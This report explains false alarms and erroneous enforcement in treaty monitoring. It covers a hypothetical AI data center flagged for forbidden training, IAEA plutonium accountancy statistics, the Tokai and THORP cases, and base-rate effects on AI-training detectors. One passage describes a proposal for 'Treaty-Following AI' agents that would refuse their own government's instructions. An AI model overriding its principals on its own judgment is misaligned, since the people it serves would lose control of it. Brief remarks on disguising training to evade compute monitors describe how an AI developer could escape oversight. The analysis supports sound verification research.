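# False alarms and erroneous enforcement by automated treaty-monitoring systems

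## How a monitoring error becomes a penalty

Arms-control treaties usually provide ways to check compliance, such as inspectors, instruments, declarations and satellites, and all of these produce errors. A seismic network can list an event that never took place, and a nuclear plant's records can show a shortage of material only because its scales are imprecise. A false report does no harm until a government acts on it, and under existing treaties many people handle a report before that happens. Some proposals for international agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) would shorten this process by letting software, or the AI chips themselves, act on what the monitors detect.

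### One data center, five stages

In a hypothetical case, several governments have agreed to limit the training of AI models (the long computation that produces a new model) while leaving everyone free to run existing ones. The limits are taken from a real draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which proposes to prohibit any training run above 10^24 FLOP (floating-point operations, the elementary steps of a computer's arithmetic) and to require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. By the paper's estimate, 16 Nvidia H100 chips would need about two years to reach the prohibited level. At that rate, 4,000 chips would need three days.

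The data center in this case has 4,000 such chips and permission to run existing models only. A national archive hires it to summarize millions of documents with one of those models, and the job runs day and night for six days. Then:

1. **Sensor reading.** Power meters record a high, flat load for six days. Ordinary chatbot traffic would have risen and fallen with the time of day. The meters are working properly.
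2. **Alarm.** Software compares the load with the pattern it expects from permitted work and flags an anomaly, which is an observation that does not fit the declared or expected activity and may have an innocent explanation. Six days at full load would be enough to train a model at twice the limit.
3. **Assessment.** Technical staff try to establish what caused the load. They can ask for the job records, rerun a sample of the declared work, or send someone to look.
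4. **Finding.** A body with legal authority concludes that the state responsible for the data center did or did not break the agreement.
5. **Response.** Somebody acts on the conclusion, with sanctions, say, or an order to give up the chips.

The software's signal in this case is a *false alarm*, a signal that a violation may have occurred when none has. Suppose the staff then misread the job records, and a council of governments votes that the state trained a forbidden model. That vote is a *false finding*, a formal conclusion that a party violated an agreement when it did not. Any sanctions that follow are *erroneous enforcement*, a penalty based on a false finding or an unverified false alarm.

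A false alarm need not lead to a false finding, and a false finding need not lead to a penalty. Under the dispute procedure that Scher and colleagues draft, the accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge a concern and five days to clarify it. In this case, the archive's contract and the job records would probably resolve the concern, and the false alarm would have caused only some embarrassment and extra work for staff. Or the council might reach its false finding but fail to agree on any penalty, in which case the state's reputation would suffer but it would keep its chips.

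The chain can also skip a stage, which is why the definition of erroneous enforcement mentions unverified alarms. The same draft allows a single state to take "Protective Actions", up to military strikes on AI hardware, where there is "credible evidence" that someone is trying to build superintelligent AI. These are meant as a last resort, and a council reviews each one, but no clause requires the state to wait for a finding before it acts. A government that mistook the archive's summaries for a secret training run could respond at stage five based only on an alarm and its own interpretation of it.

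Two other failures look similar from outside. In a *knowingly false accusation*, a rival government alleges illegal training that it knows did not happen. The accused state may suffer the same harm as from a false finding, but the cause is the accuser's dishonesty, which better sensors would do little to address. In a *missed violation*, the data center trains a forbidden model and the system raises no alarm. Designers of monitoring systems tend to worry most about missed violations, and the first remedy they try produces more false alarms.

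### Setting the alarm

Any single check of a data center has four possible outcomes.

| | The party is violating the agreement | The party is complying |
|---|---|---|
| **The system raises an alarm** | Correct detection | False alarm |
| **The system raises no alarm** | Missed violation | Correct silence |

Two probabilities describe how good the check is. The *detection probability* (left-hand column) is the chance that a test raises an alarm when a violation of a stated size has occurred. The size must be stated because a run at ten times the limit is easier to notice than one slightly above it. The *false-alarm probability* (right-hand column) is the chance that a test raises an alarm when the party is complying. Neither depends on the *base rate*, which is the share of all monitored cases that are violations, whether or not they raise an alarm. Working out how many alarms are true requires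 all three quantities.

The alarm threshold links the two probabilities. Suppose the software reduces each week's data from a data center to one score. Scores average 0 for weeks of permitted work and 2 for weeks of forbidden training, and each group follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The curves overlap, so some permitted weeks score higher than some forbidden ones, and any threshold the designers choose will misclassify some weeks.

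| Alarm threshold | Detection probability | False-alarm probability | False alarms per week among 1,000 compliant data centers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16% | 0.13% | about 1 |
| 2 | 50% | 2.3% | about 23 |
| 1 | 84% | 16% | about 159 |

Lowering the threshold from 2 to 1 catches another third of the violations but multiplies the false alarms by seven. Anyone who thinks, as Scher and colleagues do, that one missed training run could end in human extinction has a reason to accept the extra false alarms. The tradeoff is much worse if every alarm carries a penalty.

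Better measurement reduces both missed violations and false alarms. If forbidden weeks averaged 4 instead of 2, a threshold of 2 would catch about 98% of them at the same false-alarm probability of 2.3%. But a state that trains in secret will try to make its training look like permitted work, which moves the two curves closer together again. This is one reason Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect it to be difficult to classify what chips are doing from power consumption and similar outside measurements when the suspect is a well-resourced state.

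### Who assesses and who decides today

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. This monitoring is partly automated. The agency has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 400 radiation and other sensors, according to IAEA figures quoted by Scher and colleagues. People carry out the remaining steps. Under Article XII.C of the IAEA's Statute, inspectors report any non-compliance to the Director General, who passes the report to the 35-state Board of Governors. If the Board finds non-compliance, it must call on the state to remedy it and must inform the UN Security Council and General Assembly. If the state does not correct the problem within a reasonable time, the Board may curtail assistance to the state and ask for materials and equipment back.

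The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case* calls this procedure "automatic" in theory, but only in the legal sense that the Statute says "shall". In practice, a finding requires a vote. On September 9, 2026, the Board voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran's non-compliance to the Security Council, according to IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026). It was the first such referral of Iran in 20 years, according to Gauquelin and Zappei's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Findings of any kind are rare, and the Vienna research center VCDNP (2022) counted only six cases of safeguards non-compliance in the agency's history up to that year. That rarity is weak evidence about accuracy because governments can also withhold their votes from a true finding.

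Automation goes furthest in the CTBTO, the test-ban organization that monitors for nuclear explosions. Its computers detect signals, group signals from different stations into events, and issue three successive event lists within hours, all without human intervention. Analysts then review every event on the third list, according to CTBTO's *Waveform data processing and analysis*. They remove false events, separate events that the software has merged, and look for ones it missed. Their review cuts the number of events that meet the criteria for further attention by about half. The reviewed bulletin appears four to six days after an event, by the CTBTO's current figures. A further automatic screen removes events that look natural, such as earthquakes, and keeps the unclear ones. The member states then judge for themselves what an event was. If they conclude that somebody broke the ban, their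 Conference can recommend collective measures but cannot impose them, according to a Federation of American Scientists analysis of the treaty. The Conference cannot yet make such recommendations because the *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)* (1996) has not entered into force.

At the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), inspectors gather facts and two bodies of states decide how to respond. The Executive Council can ask a state to fix a problem and can recommend measures if it does not. Under Article XII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, *Measures to Redress a Situation and to Ensure Compliance, Including Sanctions*, the Conference of all the parties then decides whether to take those measures.

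Machines do much of the sensing, and in the test-ban system they also raise alarms and help sort them. None of the three treaties gives a machine the power to punish a state, and no known treaty does.

### From reporting to enforcing

An AI agreement would have to monitor different things. Scher and Thiergart examine three: where the AI chips are, whether known chips are taking part in a large training run, and whether a test of an AI model's abilities was carried out on the right model. The 2025 draft by Scher and colleagues would bring every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalent chips into declared facilities. Inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and meters for power, heat and network traffic would monitor what the chips do there, and officials could rerun declared jobs to see whether they match the declarations. Measuring network traffic would have helped the archive's data center, since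 training with current methods needs far more communication between chips than running a finished model does. Much of this technology is immature. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), a group of American, Chinese and other researchers, sort the options into oversight, proof and infrastructure and note that they vary in maturity.

Although the draft is severe, it leaves people to decide whether a violation took place, through a council that initially consists of the United States and China. The same council would control any remote off-switch built into chips. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari propose more automation in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*. They would let an anomaly in computing activity trigger an inspection without any state having to make an accusation, because under past treaties states have not used their right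 to demand an inspection when the suspect had a powerful protector. In the invented case, inspectors would arrive at the data center without anyone having asked for them, but their role would still be limited to inspecting.

An *AI enforcer* here means a proposed AI system that monitors compliance with an international agreement and can order or trigger penalties. A system that only reports hands its output to people after stage two or three, while an enforcer continues to stage five, and whether anyone looks at the evidence in between depends on its design. *AGI and lock-in*, an essay on institutions run by artificial general intelligence, considers the most ambitious version of this idea. It asks what would happen if most of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and gave it the means to defend itself.

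More modest versions rely on the chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) discusses a tamper-resistant processor attached to each AI chip and distinguishes two kinds of agreement that could use it. In a verification-based agreement, the processor only supplies evidence, and states respond to violations through other channels. In a ruleset-based agreement, the chips apply the rules themselves, for example by refusing to train a model above a certain size unless it has passed safety checks. Governments could supplement either kind by issuing operating licenses for individual chips, which they could withhold. A fixed rule in a chip is much simpler than an AI that weighs evidence, and it is debatable whether a refusal to compute is a penalty, but a mistaken refusal would still stop an operator's lawful work.

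The case for automatic enforcement starts from the weakness of current enforcement. *Smart treaties* (2025), which proposes writing international agreements as self-executing computer contracts, observes that nobody can now enforce penalties against a state without overriding its sovereignty. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) adds that threats do not work on terrorists who are indifferent to punishment or on states strong enough to resist it, whereas a chip that will not run the computation works on both. These points are reasonable, and the IAEA's voting record does not refute them, but they depend on the rule correctly separating violations from permitted work. Aarne and Petrie doubt that a chip could always do this with the technical information it has, partly because the harm in a computation often depends on how people later use the results. They also think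 an agreement based on verification would probably be more stable than one based on automatic enforcement, mainly because a state that secretly found a way around the rules would gain less of a head start.

*Treaty-Following AI* instead proposes AI agents that would refuse their own government's instructions when these breach a treaty. This is nearly the reverse of an AI enforcer, because the agents would restrain the state that deploys them and would not judge other states.

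Under the 2025 draft, the state responsible for the archive's data center would have five days to produce a contract and some job records. An enforcer that inferred training from a flat power load and could switch off the chips would stop the summaries on the third day, when the running total reached 10^24. The contract would come out only afterwards, in the complaint.

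## False-alarm probability in nuclear material accountancy

Nuclear inspectors work with real probabilities, unlike the made-up ones in the data-center example. For decades, they have checked plants for missing plutonium and uranium with statistical tests whose false-alarm probability they choose in advance. At a large plant, the yearly test can barely distinguish a missing bomb's worth of plutonium from no loss.

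### Why the books do not balance

Material accountancy works like stocktaking in a shop. At the end of a period, often a year, the plant's operator compares the material that should be there with the material that is there. The difference is the *material unaccounted for* (MUF):

MUF = opening inventory + receipts − shipments − closing inventory

Suppose a plant starts the year with 200 kg of plutonium, receives 800 kg and ships 790 kg. The books then show 210 kg. If staff measure a closing inventory of 205 kg, the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 5 kg. A negative MUF would mean that the plant had apparently gained plutonium.

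At a plant that handles only separate items, such as finished fuel assemblies, staff can count them. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) treats any non-zero material unaccounted for (MUF) at such a plant as a sign of a problem, such as a bookkeeping mistake. It expects a non-zero MUF at plants that process powders and liquids, because staff there have to measure the material instead of counting it. They weigh it or measure its volume, draw a small sample, and send the sample to a laboratory. The IAEA's statistical manual (1982) assigns a separate error to each step: the scale may be inaccurate, the sample may not represent the whole tank, and the laboratory may misjudge the concentration. Some material also coats the pipes or settles as dust inside the equipment, where it is hard to measure.

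These errors can be random or systematic. Random errors differ from one measurement to the next and partly cancel out, while systematic errors push a whole series of measurements in the same direction. A badly calibrated scale is the usual example of a systematic error. *MAPIT User's Guide* (Shoman, 2024), a manual for accountancy software, models the scale's error as constant until the next calibration.

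The distinction between random and systematic error matters most when an operator adds up many measurements. If each of n measurements has a random error with standard deviation R, and all of them share a systematic error with standard deviation S, the variance of the total (the square of its standard deviation) is nR² + n²S² (Bonner, Burr and colleagues, 2017, *Comprehensive Uncertainty Quantification in Nuclear Safeguards*). For 100 containers of 10 kg each, with R at 0.1 kg and S at 0.05 kg, the random errors contribute 1 kg to the standard deviation of the total and the systematic error contributes 5 kg, which combine to give 5.1 kg. Measuring every container four times would halve the random part but reduce the combined standard deviation only to 5.0 kg.

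Analysts combine the errors in all four terms of the balance into a single standard deviation for the MUF, usually written σ. If a scale reads half a percent heavy for both the opening and closing inventories, and the two inventories are equal, the error cancels. A calibration error in the one instrument that measures everything entering the plant remains in the balance.

The IAEA used operating experience from the 1970s to derive the relative uncertainty that a plant in normal operation should achieve. It is 0.2% for uranium enrichment, 0.5% for making plutonium fuel, 1% for reprocessing (dissolving spent reactor fuel and separating out the plutonium), and 25% for nuclear waste stores. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005) gives a similar range for reprocessing plants, 0.5 to 1% of the material passing through.

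### From sigma to an alarm

Whether a MUF of 5 kg is cause for alarm depends on sigma. Because the MUF combines many measurements, it roughly follows a bell curve, which is centered on zero if nothing is missing and on L if somebody has removed an amount L. Inspectors who care only about losses use a one-sided test, which raises an alarm when the MUF exceeds a positive threshold.

A bell curve has 5% of its area more than 1.645 standard deviations above its center. To get a false-alarm probability of 5%, inspectors therefore set the threshold at 1.645 sigma. Now suppose they also want a detection probability of 95%. The curve for a real loss must then have 95% of its area above the threshold, so its center must lie another 1.645 sigma higher up. The smallest loss that meets both conditions is

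L = 1.645 sigma + 1.645 sigma = 3.29 sigma

Inspectors most want to detect the loss of 8 kg of plutonium. The IAEA calls this a *significant quantity*, the approximate amount from which it cannot rule out someone making a nuclear explosive. Dividing 8 kg by 3.29 gives a maximum sigma of about 2.4 kg. If sigma is 1% of the plutonium a plant handles in a year, only plants that handle less than about 240 kg a year stay within that limit. The table applies the same test to larger plants.

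| Plutonium handled per year | Sigma at 1% | Loss detected with 95% probability | Chance of an alarm if 8 kg is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 240 kg | 2.4 kg | 8 kg | 95% |
| 800 kg | 8 kg | 26 kg | 26% |
| 8,000 kg | 80 kg | 263 kg | 6% |

The second row corresponds to a pilot plant that reprocesses 80 tonnes of spent fuel a year, and the third to a commercial plant ten times that size. At the commercial plant, the test raises an alarm in 5% of years when nothing is missing and in 6% of years when 8 kg is missing, so an alarm is almost no evidence of such a loss. The loss it can reliably detect is 263 kg, or nearly 33 significant quantities.

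As with the data center, fewer false alarms mean more missed violations. The 2022 glossary gives 1% as an example of a suitably small false-alarm probability, on the grounds that inspectors have to investigate every false anomaly. At 1%, the threshold rises to 2.33 sigma, and the commercial plant would have to lose about 318 kg for the test to have a 95% chance of detecting the loss. Better measurement would reduce sigma, but systematic errors limit how far it can fall.

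A dishonest operator can also use measurement uncertainty to hide a theft of material. In what the IAEA calls *diversion into MUF*, the operator takes material, records the true amounts that remain, and relies on sigma being large enough to make the shortfall look like measurement error. This is easier to hide at a careless plant with a large sigma than at a careful one. The operator can also move the MUF toward a convenient value by falsifying entries that inspectors rarely check, such as the amount of plutonium discarded in waste, which can be overstated.

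### Checking the operator's own figures

So far the test has assumed that the operator's numbers are correct. An operator who takes 10 kg from some containers and leaves the labels unchanged will report a closing inventory that is 10 kg too high, and a MUF of zero. Only measuring the containers again can reveal this.

Inspectors remeasure a random sample of n of the N containers in a group. They multiply the average difference between the operator's values and their own by N to get the *D statistic*. For example, if inspectors remeasure 20 of 200 containers and the operator's values are 0.05 kg higher on average, D is 10 kg.

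Whether 10 kg is a lot again depends on a standard deviation, in this case that of D. *The impact of metrology study sample size on uncertainty in IAEA* (Burr, Krieger and colleagues, 2016) gives the variance of D, in the simplest case, as N²(R²/n + S²), where R and S now combine the operator's and the inspector's errors. With R at 0.1 kg and S at 0.02 kg, the standard deviation of D is 6 kg. A typical alarm threshold of three standard deviations would be 18 kg, so 10 kg would not trigger an alarm. Remeasuring all 200 containers would lower the threshold only to about 13 kg, because the systematic part, S², does not shrink as n grows.

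The inspectors can also correct the operator's balance. They calculate D for each group of containers, give it the sign that the group has in the balance, and subtract the sum from the MUF. In the example with the false labels, the containers belong to the closing inventory, which enters the balance with a minus sign. D is therefore −10 kg, and MUF − D is 0 − (−10), or 10 kg. If the operator had instead hidden half of the theft in the MUF and half behind false labels, MUF − D would still be 10 kg. This makes it hard to hide a theft from this calculation, but the result also includes the inspectors' errors. The inspectors often use portable radiation detectors at the plant, while the operator has a laboratory. Burr and colleagues report that the inspectors' relative error sometimes exceeds 20%. Bonner and colleagues note that the IAEA could rely on the operator's balance alone when neither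 the individual comparisons nor the overall D look suspicious.

### Testing every month

A yearly balance can reveal a January theft only after the year has ended. Closing the balance every month can reveal the theft sooner, and it reduces sigma for each balance because less material passes through in a month. But monthly closing also means twelve tests a year, each of which can produce a false alarm.

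If monthly tests are independent and each has a 5% false-alarm probability, a plant where no material is diverted has a 46% chance (1 − 0.95¹²) of at least one false alarm a year. To reduce that yearly chance to 5%, inspectors would have to lower the monthly probability to 0.43% by raising the alarm threshold from 1.645 to 2.63 sigma.

In practice, monthly MUFs are not independent. January's closing inventory is February's opening inventory, so overestimating it lowers January's MUF and raises February's. A shared calibration error instead pushes all twelve MUFs in the same direction. To remove these correlations, analysts predict each month's MUF from those of earlier months, subtract the prediction from the actual value, and scale the difference to a standard deviation of 1. The 46% calculation applies exactly to the result, which is called SITMUF (standardized independently transformed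 MUF).

Monthly figures also let the analyst test for a pattern over time. The simplest test adds up all the MUFs so far. *Page's test*, a standard tool of industrial quality control, keeps a running score. Each month the analyst adds the new standardized result, subtracts a fixed allowance, and resets the score to zero if it is negative. With an allowance of 0.5, four monthly results of 1.0, 0.8, 1.2 and 0.9 produce scores of 0.5, 0.8, 1.5 and 1.9. None of the four results exceeds 1.645, but the score rises every month. The analyst uses simulations of a plant with no diversion to set the alarm threshold so that the false-alarm probability for the whole year is 5%.

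Bonner and colleagues compared thirteen such tests on simulated plants. In one simulation, somebody removed one sigma's worth of material a month for four months. Testing each month's MUF alone caught this 15% of the time, while Page's test on the SITMUF values almost always caught it. But at a simulated plant with a tenth of the inventory, both caught the same pattern only 18% of the time, and none of the practical tests did better than 23%. The results differed because most of the error at the first plant came from measuring the inventory and canceled out between neighboring months, while shared systematic errors dominated at the second. A scale that reads slightly wrong every month produces much the same data as a small monthly theft.

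More frequent testing does not guarantee better detection. Some specialists in the 1980s expected monthly balances to outperform yearly ones in every case, but later analysis, which Bonner and colleagues recount, showed that the yearly test is more likely to catch a thief who spreads the removals in the way that best avoids detection. Monthly balances are better at detecting a large, sudden removal, and they detect it sooner. Inspectors who worry about both can run two versions of Page's test together, one tuned to sudden losses and one to slow ones, provided they set the thresholds for the pair jointly.

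### What the IAEA aims for

The agreements that the IAEA concludes with states call for the "timely detection" of the diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material, but they don't put numbers on these terms. The agency left that to a group of technical experts, the Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation. In 1977 the group recommended values for the significant quantity, the detection time, the detection probability and the false-alarm probability. According to Cochran, it carefully described them as provisional guidelines for planning inspections and judging how well they had worked, not as requirements. The IAEA accepted them on those terms, so neither a plant too large for the goals to be met nor an inspectorate that misses them breaks any rule.

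Between 1988 and 1995 the IAEA developed its *Safeguards Criteria*, which set how often and how thoroughly inspectors should check each type of facility, regardless of the state. It has since moved to a separate plan for each state, with performance targets such as the required probability of detecting the diversion of one significant quantity (still 8 kg for plutonium) within a given time. The old criteria remain the main basis for inspections in states without such a plan.

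Detection probabilities in current use can be well below 95%. The 2022 glossary lists 20%, 50% and 90% as common levels for deciding how many items to sample. Suppose a store holds 200 containers with 1 kg of plutonium in each, and somebody has emptied eight of them. By the IAEA's formula, inspectors must check 51 containers for a 90% chance of picking at least one of the eight, 17 for a 50% chance, and 6 for a 20% chance. The calculation assumes that they will recognize an empty container when they measure it.

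Critics think the goals are too lax. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, has argued that 8 kg is about eight times too high, because a skilled designer could make a weapon from far less. Cutting the significant quantity to 1 kg would require a sigma of 0.3 kg. Cochran also objects to the timing. The IAEA's goal was to detect the theft of unirradiated plutonium within a month, although by its own estimate a prepared state could turn plutonium metal into weapon parts in seven to ten days. Both objections have force, but the yearly test at the largest plants cannot reliably detect the loss of even 8 kg, so lowering the quantity to 1 kg would make no practical difference to that test.

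The usual answer is that inspectors do not depend on the material balance alone, but also use seals, cameras and radiation monitors to watch for removals. This is a reasonable defense, although the probability that a camera will detect a removal is hard to estimate, as Bonner and colleagues acknowledge. Cameras and seals also raise false alarms, which inspectors ultimately settle by measuring the material, according to the IAEA. Measurement works well for a sealed container, which inspectors can weigh and test on its own, but badly for a plant full of pipes and tanks, where it was already the weak point. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion* warns the IAEA against concentrating on newer combinations of safeguards at the expense of basic accountancy at declared plants.

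### When sigma itself is wrong

Every probability so far assumes that the inspectors know sigma. In practice they estimate it, partly from measurements at earlier inspections. Burr and colleagues point out that a D statistic test meant to raise an alarm at three standard deviations therefore does so at three *estimated* standard deviations. If the estimate is too low, the threshold is too low, and false alarms are more common than intended.

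The effect is easy to calculate for a one-sided test.

| True sigma compared with the estimate | False-alarm probability, threshold meant to give 5% | False-alarm probability, threshold meant to give 0.13% |
|---|---|---|
| Half as large | 0.05% | practically zero |
| Equal | 5% | 0.13% |
| One and a half times as large | 14% | 2.3% |
| Twice as large | 21% | 6.7% |

When the true sigma is twice the estimate, the 5% test raises false alarms four times as often as planned, and the stricter 0.13% test fifty times as often. A test designed for extremely rare false alarms therefore depends heavily on accurate error estimates. In the first row, the threshold is unnecessarily high and hides real losses. Inspectors using the 5% test there would catch only half of the losses that a correct threshold would catch 95% of the time.

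*An Overview of Statistical Methods used in Nuclear Safeguards*, by Burr, Bonner and colleagues, compares two ways of estimating the random error when inspectors measure uranium in drums of uranium oxide powder. In its examples, adding up the known sources of error, such as variations in container thickness, gave estimates from below 0.5% to about 1%, while comparing actual measurements gave 2 to 4%. Specialists call the gap "dark uncertainty" because the calculation leaves out whatever causes the additional error.

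If inspectors tested 20 drums one at a time with a threshold of three standard deviations, they would expect a less than 3% chance of at least one false alarm. If the true error were twice what they had assumed, the chance would be about 75%. IAEA analysts avoid this mistake by using actual measurements.

But the measurements are few. Bonner and colleagues simulated a history of five inspections with ten paired measurements at each. The estimate of the operator's random error was typically off by about 10%, and by more than a third for one unusual error distribution. The estimate of the systematic error, which matters most in the total, was typically off by half. A systematic error stays the same throughout an inspection, so the fifty measurements included only five examples of it.

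Some tests are less sensitive than others to variation in the error estimates. When Bonner and colleagues varied these estimates by realistic amounts, the probability of detecting the four-month theft ranged from 11% to 92% with the running total, but stayed between 96% and 100% with Page's test on the SITMUF values. That is a good reason to prefer Page's test at a plant of that kind, although its advantage depends on the pattern of errors, as the results for the plant with the smaller inventory showed.

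### Plutonium in the equipment at Tokai

Two plants at Tokai in Japan show what a large MUF or a large uncertainty can mean when nobody has stolen anything.

The first plant made reactor fuel from plutonium and uranium powder in sealed, largely automated glove boxes. Fine dust escaped from the process and stuck to the equipment. By 1994, after about five years of operation, roughly 70 kg of plutonium had built up, or almost nine significant quantities. The operator had instruments for measuring this *hold-up* through the glove-box walls, but they were imprecise. To keep sigma at 2.4 kg, the instruments would have had to measure the 70 kg to within about 3.5%. An error of 10% would have meant a sigma of 7 kg from the hold-up alone, and a minimum detectable loss of 23 kg.

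The IAEA could not rule out a loss of 8 kg of plutonium, but it did not accuse Japan of diverting any. Better statistics would not have helped, because the uncertainty was about how much plutonium dust remained inside the equipment. The operator had to take equipment apart, recover the dust and install new glove boxes, at a reported cost of about $100 million. By late 1996 it had reduced the hold-up to less than 10 kg. Confirming an innocent explanation that everyone found plausible thus took more than two years, compared with the five days in the draft AI agreement by Scher and colleagues.

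The second plant reprocessed spent fuel. In January 2003 Japanese officials disclosed that, over some 25 years, it had recovered 206 kg less plutonium than calculations for the incoming fuel had predicted, about 3% of the 6.9 tonnes involved. A few months later they reduced the unexplained amount to 59 kg. They attributed most of the rest to plutonium in liquid waste, and smaller amounts to residue in the metal fuel casings and to radioactive decay.

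Whether 59 kg is a statistically significant loss depends almost entirely on the assumed measurement errors. If one systematic error of 1% had persisted for the whole 25 years, sigma would be 69 kg and a discrepancy of 59 kg would be unremarkable. If the errors had instead been independent from year to year, they would largely have canceled out. Sigma would then be about 14 kg, and the discrepancy would be more than four times as large, far above any usual alarm threshold. The explanation for the discrepancy also relied on figures for waste, the category with the poorest measurements and the one where a dishonest operator could most easily hide a shortfall, although nothing suggests that this happened at Tokai.

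### A real loss at THORP

At the Thermal Oxide Reprocessing Plant (THORP) at Sellafield in England, material really had gone missing. In April 2005 a remote camera found a broken pipe and about 83 cubic meters of dissolved nuclear fuel on the floor of a sealed concrete cell. The liquid contained about 20 tonnes of uranium and 160 kg of plutonium, or 20 significant quantities. Investigators concluded that the pipe had probably begun to leak by the summer of 2004 and had broken completely in January 2005.

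The pipe led to one of the tanks in which the plant measured incoming material for its accounts. The leak therefore appeared as a difference between the amount calculated from the spent fuel and the amount measured in the tank. Such calculations are imprecise, so a shortfall is easily blamed on calculation error. By the spring of 2005 the discrepancy had grown too large for that explanation, and it helped to prompt the camera inspection, though months late. The delay is roughly what one would expect statistically. At a plant with a sigma of 80 kg, a loss of 160 kg would trigger the yearly 5% test only about 64% of the time.

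Sampling failed as well as accountancy. Samples from the floor of the cell had contained dissolved uranium months earlier, but staff did not follow them up. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which investigated the leak, criticized a culture at the plant that tolerated ignoring alarms. Many people there also believed that a plant as modern as THORP could not have a serious leak. Lowering the accountancy threshold would have produced an earlier alarm, but also more false alarms at a plant where staff already ignored some.

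Nobody had diverted anything, and the operator later pumped the liquid back into tanks. An early alarm from the material balance would have correctly indicated that plutonium was missing from the process, but it would have been a false alarm if taken as evidence of a treaty violation. The test's 5% covers only alarms caused by measurement error when no material is missing. It does not include alarms caused by leaks, dust in glove boxes or plutonium in the waste, so the share of plants that set off an alarm without any diversion can be higher than 5% even when the inspectors have estimated sigma perfectly.

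## How likely an alarm is to be true

The 5% false-alarm probability in the yearly plutonium test is the chance of an alarm when no plutonium has been lost, so it doesn't mean that a given alarm is 95% certain to be true. If real losses are rare enough, nearly all of the test's alarms can be false.

### Bayes' rule

The *predictive value* of a monitor is the share of its alarms that correspond to real violations. Let b be the base rate, d the detection probability and f the false-alarm probability. Violations make up a share b of all monitored cases, and the monitor raises an alarm in a share d of them, so true alarms make up bd of all cases. The other 1 − b of cases are compliant, and the monitor raises an alarm in a share f of those. Dividing the true alarms by all alarms gives

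predictive value = bd / (bd + (1 − b)f)

This is Bayes' rule, which is often easier to use with odds. The odds of a violation after an alarm are the odds before it multiplied by d/f. The ratio d/f measures how strong the evidence is, and the base rate, b, determines the odds before the alarm. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) rates proposed verification methods on their probability of detecting a violation and their frequency of false alarms. These ratings cover d and f, but no rating of a method can supply b.

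In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested a classifier that uses chips' power draw, temperature and similar readings to distinguish AI training from other work on the same chips. Across nearly all of their 1,404 runs, the classifier had a detection probability of 98.90% and a false-alarm probability of 3.06%.

Suppose a monitor with these error rates checks 10,000 workloads, of which ten are forbidden training runs and the rest are permitted work of other kinds. The monitor detects about 10 violations and raises about 306 false alarms (3.06% of 9,990). Although it classifies 97% of the workloads correctly, its predictive value, the share of its alarms that are true, is only about 3% (10 in 316).

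This is because compliant workloads outnumber violations by 999 to 1, so false alarms on even a small share of them outnumber all the violations. For most alarms to be true, the false-alarm probability must be below about the base rate, which in this example means below 0.1%.

In the study, the predictive value (which machine-learning researchers call precision) was 97.39%. Training was common there, making up 62% of the runs and, as inferred from the precision, about 54% of the individual cases classified. Both calculations use the same error rates for the classifier and differ only in the base rate.

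If a second, fully independent monitor with the same error rates also flagged the workload, the chance that the alarm is true would rise from 3% to about 51%. Full independence means that the second monitor is no more likely to make a mistake on workloads the first misclassified than on others, and real monitors often don't meet that condition.

### Rare targets in other kinds of screening

The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) uses the same base rate, with 10 spies among 10,000 US government employees, and assumes a test more accurate than polygraphs are in practice. If examiners set the threshold to catch 8 of the spies, 1,598 loyal employees also fail, and only one in 200 of those who fail is a spy. With a stricter threshold, 39 loyal employees fail and one in 20 of those who fail is a spy, but the test catches only 2 of the 10 spies.

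The council also compared screening with criminal investigation. For one version of the test, a suspect with a 50% chance of being guilty beforehand is 81% likely to be lying if they fail, while an employee who fails in a population with one liar per 1,000 is 0.4% likely to be lying. The council advised agencies to use failed screening tests only as a reason to investigate further, never as grounds for action against an employee.

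Governments in the European Union screen airline passenger data by computer for signs of terrorism and serious crime. *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (Wernick, Söderholm and Medlar, 2025) cites an estimate that even 99.9% accuracy would produce 500,000 false positives a year. According to EDRi's *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU’s highest court*, the European Commission's own assessment found that five in six people flagged were wrongly identified, which means about 17% were correctly identified.

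Most of a monitor's alarms can still be true when the base rate is low. London's police scanned more than three million faces in a year and counted ten false alerts, a rate of 0.0003%, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports 962 arrests from the same year's deployments, about one for every 3,000 faces. If each arrest followed a correct alert, at least 99% of the alerts were correct. The false-alarm probability was some 10,000 times lower than in the workload example, but matching a face to a photograph of a particular person is a much narrower task than working out from electrical readings what a chip is computing.

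Computer security is probably a closer comparison, because its software also looks for unusual activity by an unknown party. Stefan Axelsson warned in 2000 that intrusion detectors would need very low false-alarm probabilities. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) reports that the data-mining detectors popular at the time proved unworkable because none had a false-alarm probability below about one in a thousand.

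### Training that the agreement allows

The 3% figure assumed that every training run was a violation. Real rules would probably be narrower, like the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, which prohibits only the largest runs. Suppose instead that 1,000 of the 9,990 compliant workloads are permitted training runs.

The classifier now flags 989 permitted training runs, 275 workloads that are not training, and the 10 violations. Of these alarms, 78% are for actual training, but fewer than 1% are for violations. Improving the classifier would hardly help, because even a perfect detector of training would raise 1,010 alarms, of which only 10 would be for violations.

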